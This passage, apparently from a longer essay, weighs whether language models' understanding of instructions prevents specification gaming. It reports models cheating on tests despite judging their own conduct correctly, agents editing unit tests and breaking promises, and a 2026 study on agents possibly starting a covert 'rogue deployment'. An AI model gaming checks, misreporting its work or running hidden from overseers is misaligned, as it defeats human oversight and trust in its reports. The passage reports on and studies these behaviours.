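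Even if an agent only follows habits, the training algorithm searched when it selected those habits. A company that rewards its robots for passing a flawed test may therefore get robots that exploit the flaw, even if no robot looked for a loophole.

### The objection from language understanding

Another objection is that language models understand instructions too well to exploit them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a reply by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models have a good grasp of morality and so are much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal. Thorstad gave GPT-4o Russell's goal and asked whether it would consider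 infecting everyone. It refused and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

This is a strong objection to the misreading account, because a system that can explain what is wrong with Russell's plan has not confused "cure cancer" with "run as many trials as possible". It is weaker against the incentive account, since GPT-4o's answer is another self-report, given in a conversation where nothing depended on carrying out the plan. When METR questioned o3, the model also assessed its own conduct correctly, but it had still cheated.

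Zhong and colleagues found that more capable systems generally cheated more, so understanding does not seem to be enough to prevent gaming. GPT-5 performed best but cheated often. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, however, cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that capability need not bring more gaming if developers train against it. Understanding also makes instructions more useful. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the short problems from above 85 per cent to 1 per cent, which could hardly have happened if the model had not understood the instructions.

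Thorstad mainly disputes a much larger claim, that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad accepts that training will misspecify some goals but argues that no existing case comes close to the degree of misalignment this claim requires. Agents that edit unit tests or break promises about an editing tool fall short of that degree too. METR's 2026 study comes closer, concluding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal 'rogue deployment'", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. Futurism reports that the METR researchers saw no cause for alarm yet, partly because they doubted that the agents could hide such activity on a large scale. That doubt is about the agents' abilities, but the objection from language understanding was supposed to reassure us about what they would choose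 to do.
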